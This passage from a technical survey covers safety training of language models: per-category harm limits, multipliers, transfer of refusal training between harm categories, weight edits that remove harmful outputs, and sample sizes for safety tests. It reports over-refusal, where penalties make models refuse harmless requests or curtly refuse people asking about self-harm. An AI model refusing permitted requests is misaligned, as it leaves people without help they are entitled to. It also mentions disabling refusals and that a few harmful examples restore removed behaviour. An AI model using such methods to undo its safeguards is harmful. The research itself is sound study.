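The number λ is the multiplier, and it works as the weight on harm. Training alternates between two updates. One changes the model to increase this score, and the other changes λ. In its simplest form, the second update is

new λ = max(0, λ + step size × (measured harm − limit)).

Suppose the limit is a 5% rate of harmful answers, λ starts at 1 and the step size is 10. If the model gives harmful answers 9% of the time, λ rises to 1.4. If the rate then falls to 7%, λ still rises, to 1.6. If the rate then falls to 4%, λ drops to 1.5, and training puts a little more emphasis on helpfulness.

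In the simplest theory, a limit can't reach any result that a weight couldn't, because someone who knew the final value of λ in advance could have used it as a fixed weight. A limit has an advantage because nobody knows that value in advance, and the right value changes as the model improves. This may be why Safe RLHF did better than all seven fixed weights that Dai and colleagues tried.

### One limit for each category

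With K categories, the developer sets a limit dₖ for each one, and the problem becomes

maximise average H, subject to average cₖ ≤ dₖ for every category k,

where H is helpfulness and cₖ is the harm score for category k. Each category has its own multiplier, and the score for training is

average H − λ₁(average c₁ − d₁) − … − λₖ(average cₖ − dₖ).

*L3Ms* (2024) applies the same idea to rewards in general, replacing hand-picked weights on several preference rewards with a minimum that each must meet on average.

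Separate limits catch failures that a pooled limit misses. Suppose the harmful requests are split evenly between privacy and weapons, and the model violates the rules on 1% of the privacy requests and 9% of the weapons requests. This table uses a limit of 5% and a step size of 10.

| Measured on | Violation rate | Change in the multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Both categories together | 5% | 0 |
| Privacy only | 1% | −0.4 |
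| Weapons only | 9% | +0.4 |

The pooled multiplier doesn't change, because the average exactly meets the limit. With separate limits, the penalty for weapons violations increases and the penalty for privacy violations decreases, so privacy violations may rise towards 5%. A multiplier can fall to zero once the model is under the limit, whereas a fixed penalty keeps discouraging a harm however rare it becomes. If every violation matters, the developer therefore needs to set a very low limit.

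The pooled limit is even less informative when the categories differ in size. If 95% of requests concern privacy and 5% concern weapons, the model could violate the weapons rules 81% of the time and still have an average violation rate of 5%. Rare categories may well fare worse under a pooled limit. *Every Sample Counts* (Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro, 2026) cites growing evidence that language models do worse on rare kinds of data. It warns that a model can meet a limit on average and still far exceed it on inputs that are scarce in its training data.

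A separate limit protects a rare category only if the program measures harmful responses as a share of that category's own prompts. If 0.5% of all prompts are about self-harm and the limit is 1% of all responses, a model could give self-harm methods to every person who asked for them and still pass.

If violations are measured correctly, limits are less sensitive to the mix of prompts than fixed weights are. A category with few prompts has little influence on training at first, so its violations persist, and its multiplier rises until the influence is large enough to meet the limit. The same mechanism corrects for graders with different scales. If one grader's scores are spread ten times as widely, and the developer states the limit on that scale, the multiplier settles at about a tenth of the value.

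### Safety compensation

An average can hide failures within a category as well as between categories. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. In their example, a model's answers to two prompts have harm scores of −10 and 5. The extremely cautious first answer lowers the average to −2.5, so the model meets a limit of 0 even though it gave another person a dangerous answer.

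They also observed this in training. Their starting model already met the limit on average cost but still gave unsafe answers to nearly half the prompts. Further training with such a limit did not make it safer.

Their method, Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), replaces each cost C with max(C, 0), so a negative cost counts as zero:

average of [helpfulness − λ × max(C, 0)] − KL penalty.

The costs of −10 and 5 become 0 and 5, so their average, 2.5, now exceeds the limit. In each batch, the program uses safe responses to train the model only for helpfulness, and unsafe ones to train it for both helpfulness and lower cost. The multiplier rises with the average rectified cost, up to a maximum, and never falls.

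Peng and colleagues compared RePO with Safe RLHF and with SACPO, which trains for safety and helpfulness one after the other. SACPO uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses without a separate reward model. The cost model that scored responses during training also provided the average costs and one of the two safety rates.

| Starting model | Training | Change in helpfulness | Average cost | Safe, by cost model | Safe, by GPT-4 |
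|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | – | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B | SACPO | −0.19 | −8.32 | 80.7% | 59.5% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | Supervised examples only | – | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | SACPO | +2.90 | 4.12 | 53.7% | 25.0% |
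| Llama 3.2-3B | RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

(GPT-4 judged a different set of prompts, so the two safety rates are not directly comparable.)

In the Llama model trained with Safe RLHF, very safe responses compensate for unsafe ones in the average. Its average cost is −6.92, far below zero, but the same cost model rates 23% of its responses as unsafe. On Alpaca-7B, RePO lowered the share of unsafe responses to 3.9%, compared with 9.4% for Safe RLHF, and helpfulness rose.

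Peng and colleagues treat the comparison with Safe RLHF as a test of rectification alone, but RePO also has a multiplier that never falls, which could by itself produce a safer model. Their other claim, that average limits make some answers too cautious, has less support. RePO's average costs are the lowest in the table, so its answers moved even further to the safe side, and the main results include no separate measure of over-refusal.

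Rectification would help in the earlier example of a user who wants to hurt themselves. A grader mistakenly gave a supportive answer a harm score of 0.1, and a penalty weight of 10 made a curt refusal the best answer. Suppose the program penalizes only harm above 0.2. At the same weight, the supportive answer then keeps its full 0.8 for helpfulness, the refusal gets 0.2, and the answer giving methods gets 0.9 − 10 × 0.75 = −6.6. The supportive answer now wins at any weight above about 0.13. If the grader's error were 0.3, however, the supportive answer would again lose to the refusal at weights above 6, and under RePO each such error would permanently raise the multiplier.

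### Rare categories and impossible limits

A multiplier depends on the measured violation rate, which is unreliable for rare categories. If 0.5% of prompts are about self-harm, a batch of 256 contains about 1.3 such prompts on average, and 28% of batches contain none. When a batch contains one, the measured violation rate is either 0% or 100%. With a limit of 5% and a step size of 10, the multiplier then falls by 0.5 after a safe answer and rises by 9.5 after an unsafe one.

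If the true violation rate is 5%, the multiplier's falls and jumps roughly cancel over time. But at any moment, the penalty on self-harm mostly reflects how recently the last violation happened. This adds to the noise that a rare violation causes within a GRPO group. A smaller step would make the multiplier smoother but slower to respond. Estimating a 5% rate with a standard error of one percentage point takes about 475 answers, or 370 batches, and the model keeps changing throughout.

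The simplest remedy is to draw more prompts from rare categories. This would also give those categories more influence under fixed weights, but it need not change the final balance under limits, because a category's multiplier can settle at a lower value when that category appears more often.

Limits can also be impossible to meet together. If all the limits are on harm, a model can usually meet them by refusing everything, so the conflict tends to appear when the developer adds a limit on refusals. Even a single limit can be impossible to meet without over-refusal if it is below the grader's false-alarm rate. Suppose the grader wrongly flags 2% of good answers about hate speech, and the limit is 1%. A model that gives only good answers would still exceed the limit by one percentage point, so with a step size of 10 the multiplier would grow by 0.1 at every update and by 100 over 1,000 updates.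 Eventually the model would learn to stop answering such questions.

### Fixed penalties, confidence tests and convergence proofs

Certifiable Safe RLHF, a method from 2025, replaces the moving multiplier with a fixed penalty for each unit of harm above the limit. The idea comes from the theory of exact penalties. If the penalty is larger than any gain in helpfulness the model could get by going over the limit, going over never raises the total reward. For example, when an extra unit of harm can add at most 3 points of helpfulness, any penalty above 3 points per unit is enough.

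A fixed penalty is attractive for rare categories because one unlucky answer can't make it jump. But the developer has to know the largest possible gain for each category, and the safe choice is to guess high, which also raises the penalty for false alarms. The developer still has to choose weights, though this is easier because each weight only has to be large enough.

According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), HC-RLHF (2025) replaces the limit on the average harm score with a guarantee that holds with high confidence. It uses the Seldonian framework, in which a program trains a candidate model on part of the data and accepts it only if it passes a statistical safety test on the rest.

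For rare categories, such a test needs a lot of data. To show with 95% confidence that a violation rate is below 1%, a developer needs 299 test answers without a single violation. If self-harm makes up 0.5% of prompts, getting that many answers takes about 60,000 randomly chosen prompts, or a test set written for the category. For 95% confidence in all 14 categories at once, a simple correction for multiple tests raises the number to 561 answers per category. A pass would only mean that the grader found no violations on prompts like those in the test.

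RAD, a 2026 follow-up to HC-RLHF, constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of the average. Such a constraint usually means that the share of responses above any given cost must be no larger than in a reference distribution, so a very cautious answer can't compensate for a dangerous one.

The multiplier may also swing. It rises while the model is too harmful, and by the time harm falls below the limit, it may be so high that the model has become far too cautious. It then drops, and harm returns. Many mathematical guarantees for such methods cover only the average over all the models from training, but a developer releases the last one. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) gives a guarantee for the last model, with several objectives. Its "optimistic" updates correct for the latest change in the gradient, so training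 responds to a swing sooner. Such a proof doesn't help if the grader is wrong, because training then settles on the wrong answer.

### A limit on every example

Hounie and colleagues gave each training example, rather than each category, its own limit and multiplier. They used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from fixed examples, so their results are not direct evidence about reinforcement learning.

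The safety experiment used a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, trained on harmless instructions and about 12,000 examples from BeaverTails. The objective was to stay close to a helpful but unsafe model. The probability of refusal had to be above a minimum on every harmful prompt and below a maximum on every harmless one.

The relaxed version of the method also allows for limits that are impossible to meet. It can loosen the limit on a particular example by an amount u, with a penalty of β × u². In the best solution, u equals the example's multiplier divided by 2β. With β = 10, an example with a multiplier of 4 has its limit loosened by 0.2. Without this change, the multiplier of a mislabelled example would keep growing. With it, the example can exceed its limit by a modest amount without distorting the rest of training.

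The table shows how far each trained model moved from the original, measured by KL divergence on harmless instructions. It also shows how many of each model's responses to PKU-SafeRLHF prompts the Safe RLHF cost model rated harmless. The two rows for the average limit use different values for that limit.

| Method | KL divergence | Harmless responses |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | 1.9 | 71% ± 9 |
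| Limit on the average, −0.32 | 0.37 | 53% ± 10 |
| Limit on the average, −0.24 | 5 | 78% ± 30 |
| Limit on every example | 0.2 | 96% ± 2 |
| Relaxed limits, β = 20 | 0.12 | 77% ± 2 |
| Relaxed limits, β = 10 | 0.087 | 60% ± 1 |

A limit on every example produced the safest model and changed the model less than any average limit or fixed penalty did. This model refused every held-out harmful prompt from BeaverTails. It lost 5% on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions, while the other methods lost 9% when they reached the same refusal rate.

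The advantage may be somewhat exaggerated, because at least one competing method performed far below its published results. Hounie and colleagues got 45% to 47% harmless responses from SafeDPO, a version of DPO with a strict safety constraint. Kim, Kim and colleagues report nearly 100% safety on PKU-SafeRLHF data in *SafeDPO*, "at the cost of conservativeness". The two teams used different training set-ups, and the method may need careful tuning.

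Tightening the pooled limit may not fix safety compensation. Hounie and colleagues tried a tighter average limit on a task unrelated to harm, in which a model ranks search results, and it didn't reduce the largest violations. A larger fixed penalty made moderate violations rarer but also left the largest ones in place. Both methods helped mostly on examples that were already easy.

Their tool-calling experiment is more relevant to categories, because the model had to choose between calling a tool, asking a follow-up question, and saying that it couldn't answer. With a limit on the average, it got better at recognising questions it couldn't answer but worse at knowing when to ask a follow-up question. With a limit on every example, it improved more evenly on both. These categories are kinds of response, not harms, but the result shows that one category can improve while another gets worse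 under an average limit in a real model.

A limit on every example also avoids the noise from small batches, since the multiplier for a self-harm prompt doesn't depend on how many similar prompts the batch contains. But the safety experiment used refusal as the target for every harmful prompt, so the developer would have to replace that target with a supportive answer for self-harm. Each multiplier also applies to a particular training example, so the method helps with new prompts only as far as the model generalises.

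### An experiment with one constraint per category

Hounie and colleagues note that others had already extended the average limit to several costs at once and to categories of unsafe content. The work on categories, *Cat-DPO* (Yang, Nian and colleagues, 2026), is the closest experiment to the separate limits described above. It starts from the same objection to pooled scores, that a model can look safe on average and remain relatively unsafe in a minority of categories. It treats safety training as an optimisation problem with one constraint per harm category, and solves it with a form of DPO.

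Cat-DPO uses a separate safety margin for each category in place of a penalty in a reward. A margin is the amount by which the model must prefer the safe response in a pair to the unsafe one. In a typical version of DPO with a margin, the strength of the training signal from a pair is

1 / (1 + exp(gap − margin)),

where the gap measures how much more the model has come to favor the safe response since training began. With a gap of 1, the signal is 0.27 at a margin of 0 and 0.73 at a margin of 2. Raising the margin for one category from 0 to 2 would therefore make such a pair count about 2.7 times as much.

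The margins in Cat-DPO change during training, much as multipliers do. A category's margin tightens while the model still produces unsafe responses in it, and relaxes once the model has caught up. Yang and colleagues tested the method on two language models against six other preference-learning methods. Cat-DPO improved overall helpfulness and harmlessness, and reduced both the variation in safety between categories and the gap between the best and worst categories.

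A narrower gap can also come from the best categories getting worse, as the privacy category might in the two-category example. Here overall harmlessness rose as well, so the weaker categories probably improved by more than any strong ones lost. This is the best available evidence that separate constraints help the categories a pooled score neglects. But it comes from preference pairs, and separate limits in reinforcement learning might not have the same effect. The comparison with other algorithms also can't show how much of the gain came from separating the categories and how much from letting the margin adapt. To find out, a developer would have to rerun Cat-DPO with one adaptive margin shared by every harm.

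## Does training on one category of harm change behaviour on the others?

Training on one category of harm usually changes behaviour on the others, mostly for the better. Models that learn to refuse one kind of harmful request tend to refuse other kinds, including some that never came up in training, which researchers call transfer. The best evidence comes from two experiments on behaviour, one using imitation training and one using direct edits to a model's weights, and from two studies of what happens inside models. None of the four adds a reward term for a single category, so they are only indirect evidence about what such a term would do.

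### Training on harassment alone

Training a model on a narrow set of bad answers, such as poor medical advice, can make it behave badly in general, an effect known as emergent misalignment. *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas* (Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests whether, conversely, training on good answers about one kind of harm makes a model safer on the others.

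The experiment used 12 copies of Mistral-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, which had first been taught to follow instructions without any safety training. Each copy was then trained to imitate 1,000 examples, half of them ordinary helpful answers and half good responses to harmful requests. The harmful requests came from many categories for four "broad" models, were all about harassment for another four, and were all about illegal acts for the last four.

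Each set of requests produced four models because the team wrote the good responses in four ways. A larger model, Hermes 3, criticised and rewrote harmful answers according to one of four constitutions, which are written lists of principles:

- consequentialist, which judges an action by its outcomes;
- deontological, which forbids some acts whatever their outcomes;
- virtuous, which asks the model to use good judgement and decide for itself whether to comply;
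- subordinate, which tells the model to serve goals that humans set.

All four led to a refusal when a user asked how to ruin a coworker's reputation, but the reasons differed. The consequentialist response mentioned the damage to the team, and the deontological one mentioned the coworker's dignity.

A request about harassment can also involve another harm, which would make transfer look stronger than it is. The team therefore used two language models to check 700 candidate harassment prompts for chemical or biological content, and removed the two prompts that the models flagged. The same check found no misinformation in 700 prompts about illegal acts. The team screened no other pairs of categories for overlap.

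The team tested the models on 240 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public set of such requests. Each model answered every request five times, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the answers were harmful. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers, averaged over the four constitutions.

| Test category (number of requests) | No safety training | Broad training | Harassment only | Illegal acts only |
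|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological (42) | 98% | 10% | 39% | 9% |
| Cybercrime (52) | 89% | 12% | 32% | 15% |
| Harassment (21) | 86% | 4% | 6% | 10% |
| General harm (18) | 96% | 3% | 9% | 8% |
| Illegal acts (53) | 93% | 7% | 16% | 10% |
| Misinformation (54) | 91% | 9% | 27% | 20% |
| All (240) | 92% | 9% | 25% | 13% |

Training on one category of harm greatly reduced harmful answers in another, but by less than broad training did. Training on harassment alone cut harmful answers about chemical and biological subjects from 98% to 39%, or two-thirds of the reduction from broad training. Training on illegal acts alone cut harmful answers about misinformation from 91% to 20%, or 86% of the reduction from broad training.

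Illegal acts were the better category to train on. Models trained on it did as well as the broad ones on chemical and biological requests, but that comparison is less reliable because the team did not screen the illegal-acts prompts for chemical content. The paper's sample question from the chemical and biological test is about where to buy party drugs, and the illegal-acts training prompts could easily include similar questions.

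The constitution also made a difference:

| Constitution | Broad training, all requests | Harassment training, chemical and biological requests | Illegal-acts training, misinformation requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequentialist | 7.8% | 31.9% | 24.4% |
| Deontological | 6.3% | 36.7% | 15.2% |
| Virtuous | 4.4% | 44.3% | 13.3% |
| Subordinate | 15.8% | 44.3% | 28.9% |

The virtuous constitution gave the safest model after broad training, but it tied for last on chemical and biological requests after harassment training. The way a model learns to explain its refusals may affect how far they extend to other categories of harm. Some of these gaps could be chance, though. The significance tests treat five answers to the same request as five separate trials, so the 42 chemical and biological requests count as 210. For a harm rate of 37%, the true standard error is between 3.3 and 7.4 percentage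 points, depending on how similar the five answers are. The gap of about five points between the consequentialist and deontological models could therefore be chance, but the fall from 98% is far too large to be.

This experiment probably overstates how much a reward term for one category would reduce harm in the others. The starting model had no safety training, so almost any safety training would have helped. Most developers would add the term to a model that already refuses most harmful requests, so its behaviour in the other categories would have less room to improve and more room to get worse. A model that refuses everything would also have a low harm rate, although the 500 helpful examples should have limited that problem.

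### A change in moral views

The training also changed which ethical statements the models agreed with. Del Pinal and colleagues asked each model whether it would say things like "I should listen to direction from my superiors", using 360 statements associated with four ethical outlooks. The table shows how often the models agreed with the statements for two of these outlooks.

| Model | Agrees with duty-based ethics | Agrees with utilitarian ethics |
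|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 63% | 61% |
| Harassment only, deontological | 96% | 35% |
| Harassment only, consequentialist | 32% | 84% |

The two models trained to refuse the same harassment requests ended up with nearly opposite moral views. The other constitutions had weaker effects. After harassment training, the subordinate model's agreement with deferring to authority rose from 57% to 68%. The virtuous model had little room to change because the original model already agreed with 93% of the statements about virtue.

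Del Pinal and colleagues explain this transfer between categories with the idea that a model learns to imitate many characters from its pretraining text, and that later training selects one of them. On this account, a model trained to refuse harassment requests on principle behaves like a character who would also refuse to help with a weapon.

If that is right, a reward term for one category of harm might transfer less than these examples did. The examples contained reasons, such as every person's "inviolable dignity", and the model learned to repeat them. A penalty on harassment gives the model only a score. It would reinforce principled explanations only if the grader happened to score them higher, and a curt refusal would usually score just as well.

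### Editing a model for one category at a time

Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*, worked with models that already had some safety training. They took six Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 12 billion parameters and edited each one separately for crime, hate, health advice, legal advice and sexual content. The edit has three steps:

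1. Give the model a harmful prompt followed by the start of a refusal, such as "I can't assist with that", and then the same prompt followed by the start of a compliant answer. Find the parts of the network that contribute most to the difference in what the model predicts next. These parts, called a circuit, contain less than 5% of the model's parameters.
2. Train one copy of the model to refuse the harmful prompts and another to comply, changing only the circuit.
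3. Subtract the second copy's weights from the first's, multiply the difference by a chosen strength, and add it to the original model.

The team chose the strength that gave the most refusals of harmful prompts while keeping refusals of harmless ones below 10%, or 15% for health and legal advice.

They then tested every edited model on every category, using 440 requests from SORRY-Bench, a refusal test. The tables show how often two of the models refused, to the nearest percent. Each column is a separate edit, and bold marks the cells where the edit matches the test category. Some rows include neighbouring topics, such as self-harm and suicide in the hate row.

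Llama-3.1-8B:

| Test category | Unedited | Crime edit | Hate edit | Health edit | Legal edit | Sexual edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 88% | **98%** | 96% | 97% | 99% | 99% |
| Hate | 76% | 95% | **86%** | 95% | 95% | 96% |
| Health | 50% | 90% | 80% | **80%** | 90% | 90% |
| Legal | 65% | 100% | 95% | 100% | **100%** | 100% |
| Sexual | 68% | 98% | 93% | 95% | 98% | **98%** |

Gemma-3-4B:

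| Test category | Unedited | Crime edit | Hate edit | Health edit | Legal edit | Sexual edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 64% | **93%** | 85% | 94% | 86% | 92% |
| Hate | 65% | 93% | **84%** | 91% | 86% | 94% |
| Health | 10% | 60% | 60% | **50%** | 50% | 70% |
| Legal | 30% | 95% | 55% | 70% | **75%** | 80% |
| Sexual | 70% | 90% | 93% | 95% | 90% | **98%** |

Refusals rose in all 40 cells where the edit and the test category differ. Across all six models, counting only each category's core topics, refusals fell in two of 120 such cells. Both drops were for requests in the legal category to Llama-3.2-3B, where refusals went from 90% to 80% after the hate edit and after the health edit, a difference of one or two requests.

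The matching edit beat all four others in only one of the ten rows, sexual content on Gemma-3-4B. The hate edit produced the fewest refusals of hateful requests in both models, and on Gemma-3-4B the crime edit increased refusals in the legal category much more than the legal edit did. The edits seem to have made the models more likely to refuse in general. "Selective" in the paper's title refers to the difference between harmful and harmless requests, and the results show little selectivity between categories of harm.

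The training prompts may be part of the reason. The paper's example of a harmful health prompt asks for three words about feeling unwell, and its legal example asks for three terms defining a court verdict. A model that learns to refuse those prompts probably becomes more likely to refuse any prompt.

These tests also count every refusal as a success, so a score can improve even when the answers get worse. Refusals in the hate row rise from 76% to 95%, but some of the new ones may be curt replies to people asking about suicide, modelled on phrases like "I must politely decline".

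### What the edits cost

Each edit of Llama-3.1-8B had a different cost:

| Edit | Harmless requests refused | Instructions followed correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2% | 73.9% |
| Crime | 2.6% | 73.0% |
| Hate | 1.0% | 74.3% |
| Health | 10.8% | 68.9% |
| Legal | 6.2% | 68.9% |
| Sexual | 7.2% | 65.4% |

Scores on mathematics and general knowledge changed by less than 1.5 percentage points. The sexual-content edit had the largest effect on an unrelated skill, lowering the instruction-following score by 8.5 points. The hate edit had almost no effect on unrelated skills, but it also transferred least to the other categories of harm.

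Kasliwal and colleagues also tried ordinary imitation training on about 700 refusals from one category, with no helpful examples to balance them. On Gemma-3-4B, this raised the refusal rate for harmless requests from 0.4% to 19% when the category was hate, and to 91% when it was legal advice. Both models would have scored nearly perfectly on a test that included only harmful requests.

The team combined edits as well, which is closer to what a developer with several category terms would do. On Gemma-3-4B, they merged the edits for sexual content and health:

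| Requests refused | Sexual edit alone | Health edit alone | Both edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 88.2% | – | 82.2% |
| Health | – | 53.0% | 39.6% |
| Harmless | 6.4% | 6.0% | 1.6% |

Each of these edits had helped with the other's category when used alone, but merging them made the model refuse less in both categories. Refusals of harmless requests fell too, so merging probably just weakened the overall effect on refusal. On Llama-3.2-3B, merging changed the results by only about two points. Even when each edit transfers well on its own, then, the gains may not add up when the edits are merged.

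### Shared weights for producing harm

Training on one category of harm, such as weapons, is more likely to affect behaviour on another, such as hate speech, if the same parts of the network handle both. Kasliwal and colleagues found a great deal of overlap between categories in Llama-3.1-8B. The circuit for each category contains a fifth of the eligible channels, and any two circuits share about 73% of their channels, compared with 20% for two random selections of the same size.

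The overlap is weaker evidence than it looks, because the method finds circuits by comparing refusals with compliant answers and uses the same stock phrases for every category. Some of the shared channels may handle phrases like "I can't assist with that" rather than harm. The choice of channels also mattered less in one of the two models, Gemma-3-4B, where editing the channels ranked lowest for sexual content gave 70.6% refusals, compared with 74.2% for those ranked highest.

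Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, avoided this problem by studying how models write harmful answers once refusal is out of the way. They collected harmful answers from models whose refusals they had disabled, and gave every weight W in the network a score:

score = W × (rate at which the loss changes as W increases).

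The loss is low when the model assigns a high probability to the harmful answer. Suppose a weight is 0.5 and the loss falls by 0.2 per unit increase in the weight. The score is 0.5 × −0.2 = −0.1, so setting the weight to zero would raise the loss by about 0.1 and make the harmful answer less likely. A negative score therefore means that the weight helps produce harmful answers.

The team set the weights with the most negative scores to zero, except those that also mattered for ordinary instructions. This removed only 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights, or about 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion. Harmful answers fell sharply, and most general abilities remained.

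To test transfer, the researchers chose the weights using one category of harm and tested the model on another. They removed any training prompt that fitted both categories, such as a request for malware that steals personal data when the test category was privacy. They also disabled the model's refusals and wrote the first words of a compliant answer for it, so that it couldn't pass the test by refusing. Weights chosen from malware answers alone reduced hate speech, instructions for physical harm, and adult content. Almost every pair of categories gave a similar result. The weights for different harms overlapped substantially, while the overlap between the weights for harm and those for trivia questions was close to zero.

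Orgad and colleagues caution that the weights are necessary for producing harmful answers but not sufficient, since a model with only those weights would not work at all. The knowledge remains in the model after pruning, and training on 30 harmful examples brought back much of the behaviour. The pruned models also refused more harmless questions about financial advice.

Safety training seems to create this sharing. Orgad and colleagues tested OLMo-3-7B using the checkpoints its developers had released from each stage of training. With refusals disabled, the researchers could remove harmful answers without much damage to other abilities only after the model had trained on preferences between better and worse answers. Most developers train on all harms together, often with a pooled score, so the sharing may partly result from that choice. A model trained with separate terms from the start might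 handle harms more separately, but the researchers did not test such a model.

### Signals specific to one harm

Models also represent some differences between harms. In *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) looked for these differences in activations, the numbers a network computes as it reads a prompt. They studied 11 harm categories in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

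For each category they wrote 100 pairs of prompts that differed mainly in whether they were harmful. One pair asks for a plan for a hidden indoor operation to grow cannabis, or to grow heirloom tomatoes. The average difference in activations between the harmful and harmless prompts gives a direction for that category, v. Prompts pooled from all the categories give a direction for harm in general, g, which the team scaled to length 1. They then removed the general part from the category's direction:

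category residual = v − (v · g) g.

In two dimensions, if v is (3, 2) and g is (1, 0), the residual is (0, 2). The residual contains whatever the model represents about a category, such as adult content, beyond the fact that it is harmful.

The team added each residual to the activations for harmless prompts and asked the model whether the prompt could cause harm. The residuals for adult content and for hate, harassment and violence often made it answer yes. Those for child abuse, physical harm, illegal activity and privacy had smaller effects, and those for malware, economic harm, fraud, political campaigning and financial advice had little or no effect. The ranking of the categories by effect was almost the same in all three models, with correlations from 0.89 to 0.97.

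Refusals followed a less consistent pattern, with correlations between models from 0.59 to 0.80. In Qwen2.5-7B, the residual for hate, harassment and violence raised judgements of harm by 60.6 percentage points but caused refusals in 1.0% of cases. The residual for illegal activity raised judgements of harm by 5.1 points and caused refusals in 7.1% of cases. With about 100 prompts, these rates represent one refusal and seven, too few to estimate either rate precisely. But the first result shows that a model can judge a prompt to be harmful and still answer it.

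The two findings are compatible because Park and colleagues studied how a model recognises harm in a prompt, whereas Orgad and colleagues studied how it writes a harmful response. The category signals are also linked to the shared one. When Park and colleagues added a residual at one layer, activations in later layers usually moved towards the general direction for harm, and they moved further than after a random change of the same size. A model may therefore start with a fairly specific signal, such as one for hate speech, and turn part of it into a general signal for harm.

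If training works through these signals, a penalty on malware should affect other categories more than a penalty on adult content would. The malware residual has almost no effect of its own, so a model that learns to refuse malware would have to rely mostly on the general signal. This is a guess, since Park and colleagues changed activations in already trained models and did no training themselves. They also used a single taxonomy and detected refusals by searching for fixed phrases.

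### What a reward term could do differently

Adding a reward term for one category could also worsen behaviour on others by weakening their reward terms. In the tool-calling experiments described earlier, a new term weakened the existing ones because they all competed for influence on each update. The transfer studies could not detect this effect because they had no other reward terms to weaken. A penalty on weapons might therefore make a model more cautious about every harm through the shared mechanism while diluting the penalty on privacy violations.

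To measure the balance, a developer would train one version of a model with all its category terms and another with one term removed and the others at their original strength, then test both versions on every category. Each version needs several training runs, since two runs with the same reward can produce different models. Kasliwal and colleagues used only one run for each edit.

### How large the test must be

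Most safety tests have too few prompts per category to detect a small loss. The health rows in the SORRY-Bench tables rest on 10 requests. If a model's true refusal rate is 90%, the standard error with 10 requests is

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 10) ≈ 0.095,

or 9.5 percentage points. Such a model would refuse all ten about 35% of the time and eight or fewer about 26% of the time. On Gemma-3-4B, the sexual-content edit beat the health edit on health requests by 70% to 50%, which is a difference of two requests.

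For two models with true refusal rates p₁ and p₂, the number of prompts needed for each model is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

| Fall in the refusal rate | Prompts needed for each model |
|---|---|
| From 90% to 80% | about 200 |
| From 90% to 85% | about 680 |
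| From 90% to 88% | about 3,800 |
| From 99% to 98% | about 2,300 |

The last row matters most for severe harms. A fall from 99% to 98% looks trivial, but it doubles the number of harmful answers.

These numbers assume that each model gets its own random sample of prompts. Fewer prompts are needed if both models get the same ones, because hard prompts are then hard for both. For example, about 275 prompts are enough if 7% change from refused to answered and 2% change the other way, a net fall of five points in the refusal rate. Asking for several answers to each prompt helps less, because the answers tend to be similar.

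Testing every category against every other can also produce false positives. With 14 categories, each reward term could affect 13 others, which makes 182 possible effects. If none were real, a 5% false-alarm rate would still produce about nine apparent effects, and around half of those would look like a penalty on one harm making another worse. These false alarms would also tend to cluster, because all 13 comparisons for a category use the same original model. If that model happened to do unusually well on privacy, every other term would seem to damage privacy.

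With a simple correction for 182 comparisons, the number of prompts needed to detect a fall from 90% to 85% rises to about 1,750 per category, or 24,500 for all 14. It takes less work to use the first round to identify possible losses, then retest only those, with fresh prompts and newly trained models. An apparent loss that was due only to chance has about a 2.5% probability of appearing again in the same direction.

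## Do stronger safety terms make models refuse harmless requests?

Stronger safety terms usually make a model refuse more harmless requests, unless another part of the reward discourages refusal. Developers have found several ways to do that, and the best recent methods sharply reduce harmful answers with almost no added refusal. The experiments all used pooled safety scores, so they don't show how a penalty on one harm category affects a model's answers to harmless questions about the same topic.

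### Why refusing is the safest way to score well

A short refusal avoids every harm penalty because it contains almost nothing that a grader could flag as hateful, sexual or violent. A useful answer to a sensitive question can lose reward if any one grader flags it by mistake.

Separate category terms can make this worse because small errors add up across categories. Suppose a developer uses 14 category terms with a weight of 5 each, and a good answer gets a harm score of 0.01 in every category. The answer loses 14 × 5 × 0.01 = 0.7. In the earlier self-harm example, the supportive answer scored only 0.6 higher than the curt refusal on helpfulness, so a loss of 0.7 would put the refusal ahead. A pooled grader with the same error and weight would subtract only 0.05.

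The same thing happens with graders that answer yes or no. If each of 14 graders wrongly flags 1% of good answers, and their mistakes are independent, then 1 − 0.99¹⁴, or about 13%, of good answers receive at least one penalty. A developer who splits a pooled penalty into categories could therefore increase over-refusal without making any grader less accurate.

Whether a model refuses harmless requests also depends on its training prompts. If it trains only on harmful requests, refusing is never a mistake, so it can't learn from the reward which requests it should answer.

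### An early warning from supervised training

Researchers saw the problem before most of them used reinforcement learning for safety. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on 20,000 ordinary instructions plus 100 to 2,000 safety examples. Each paired a harmful request with a safe response, usually a refusal.

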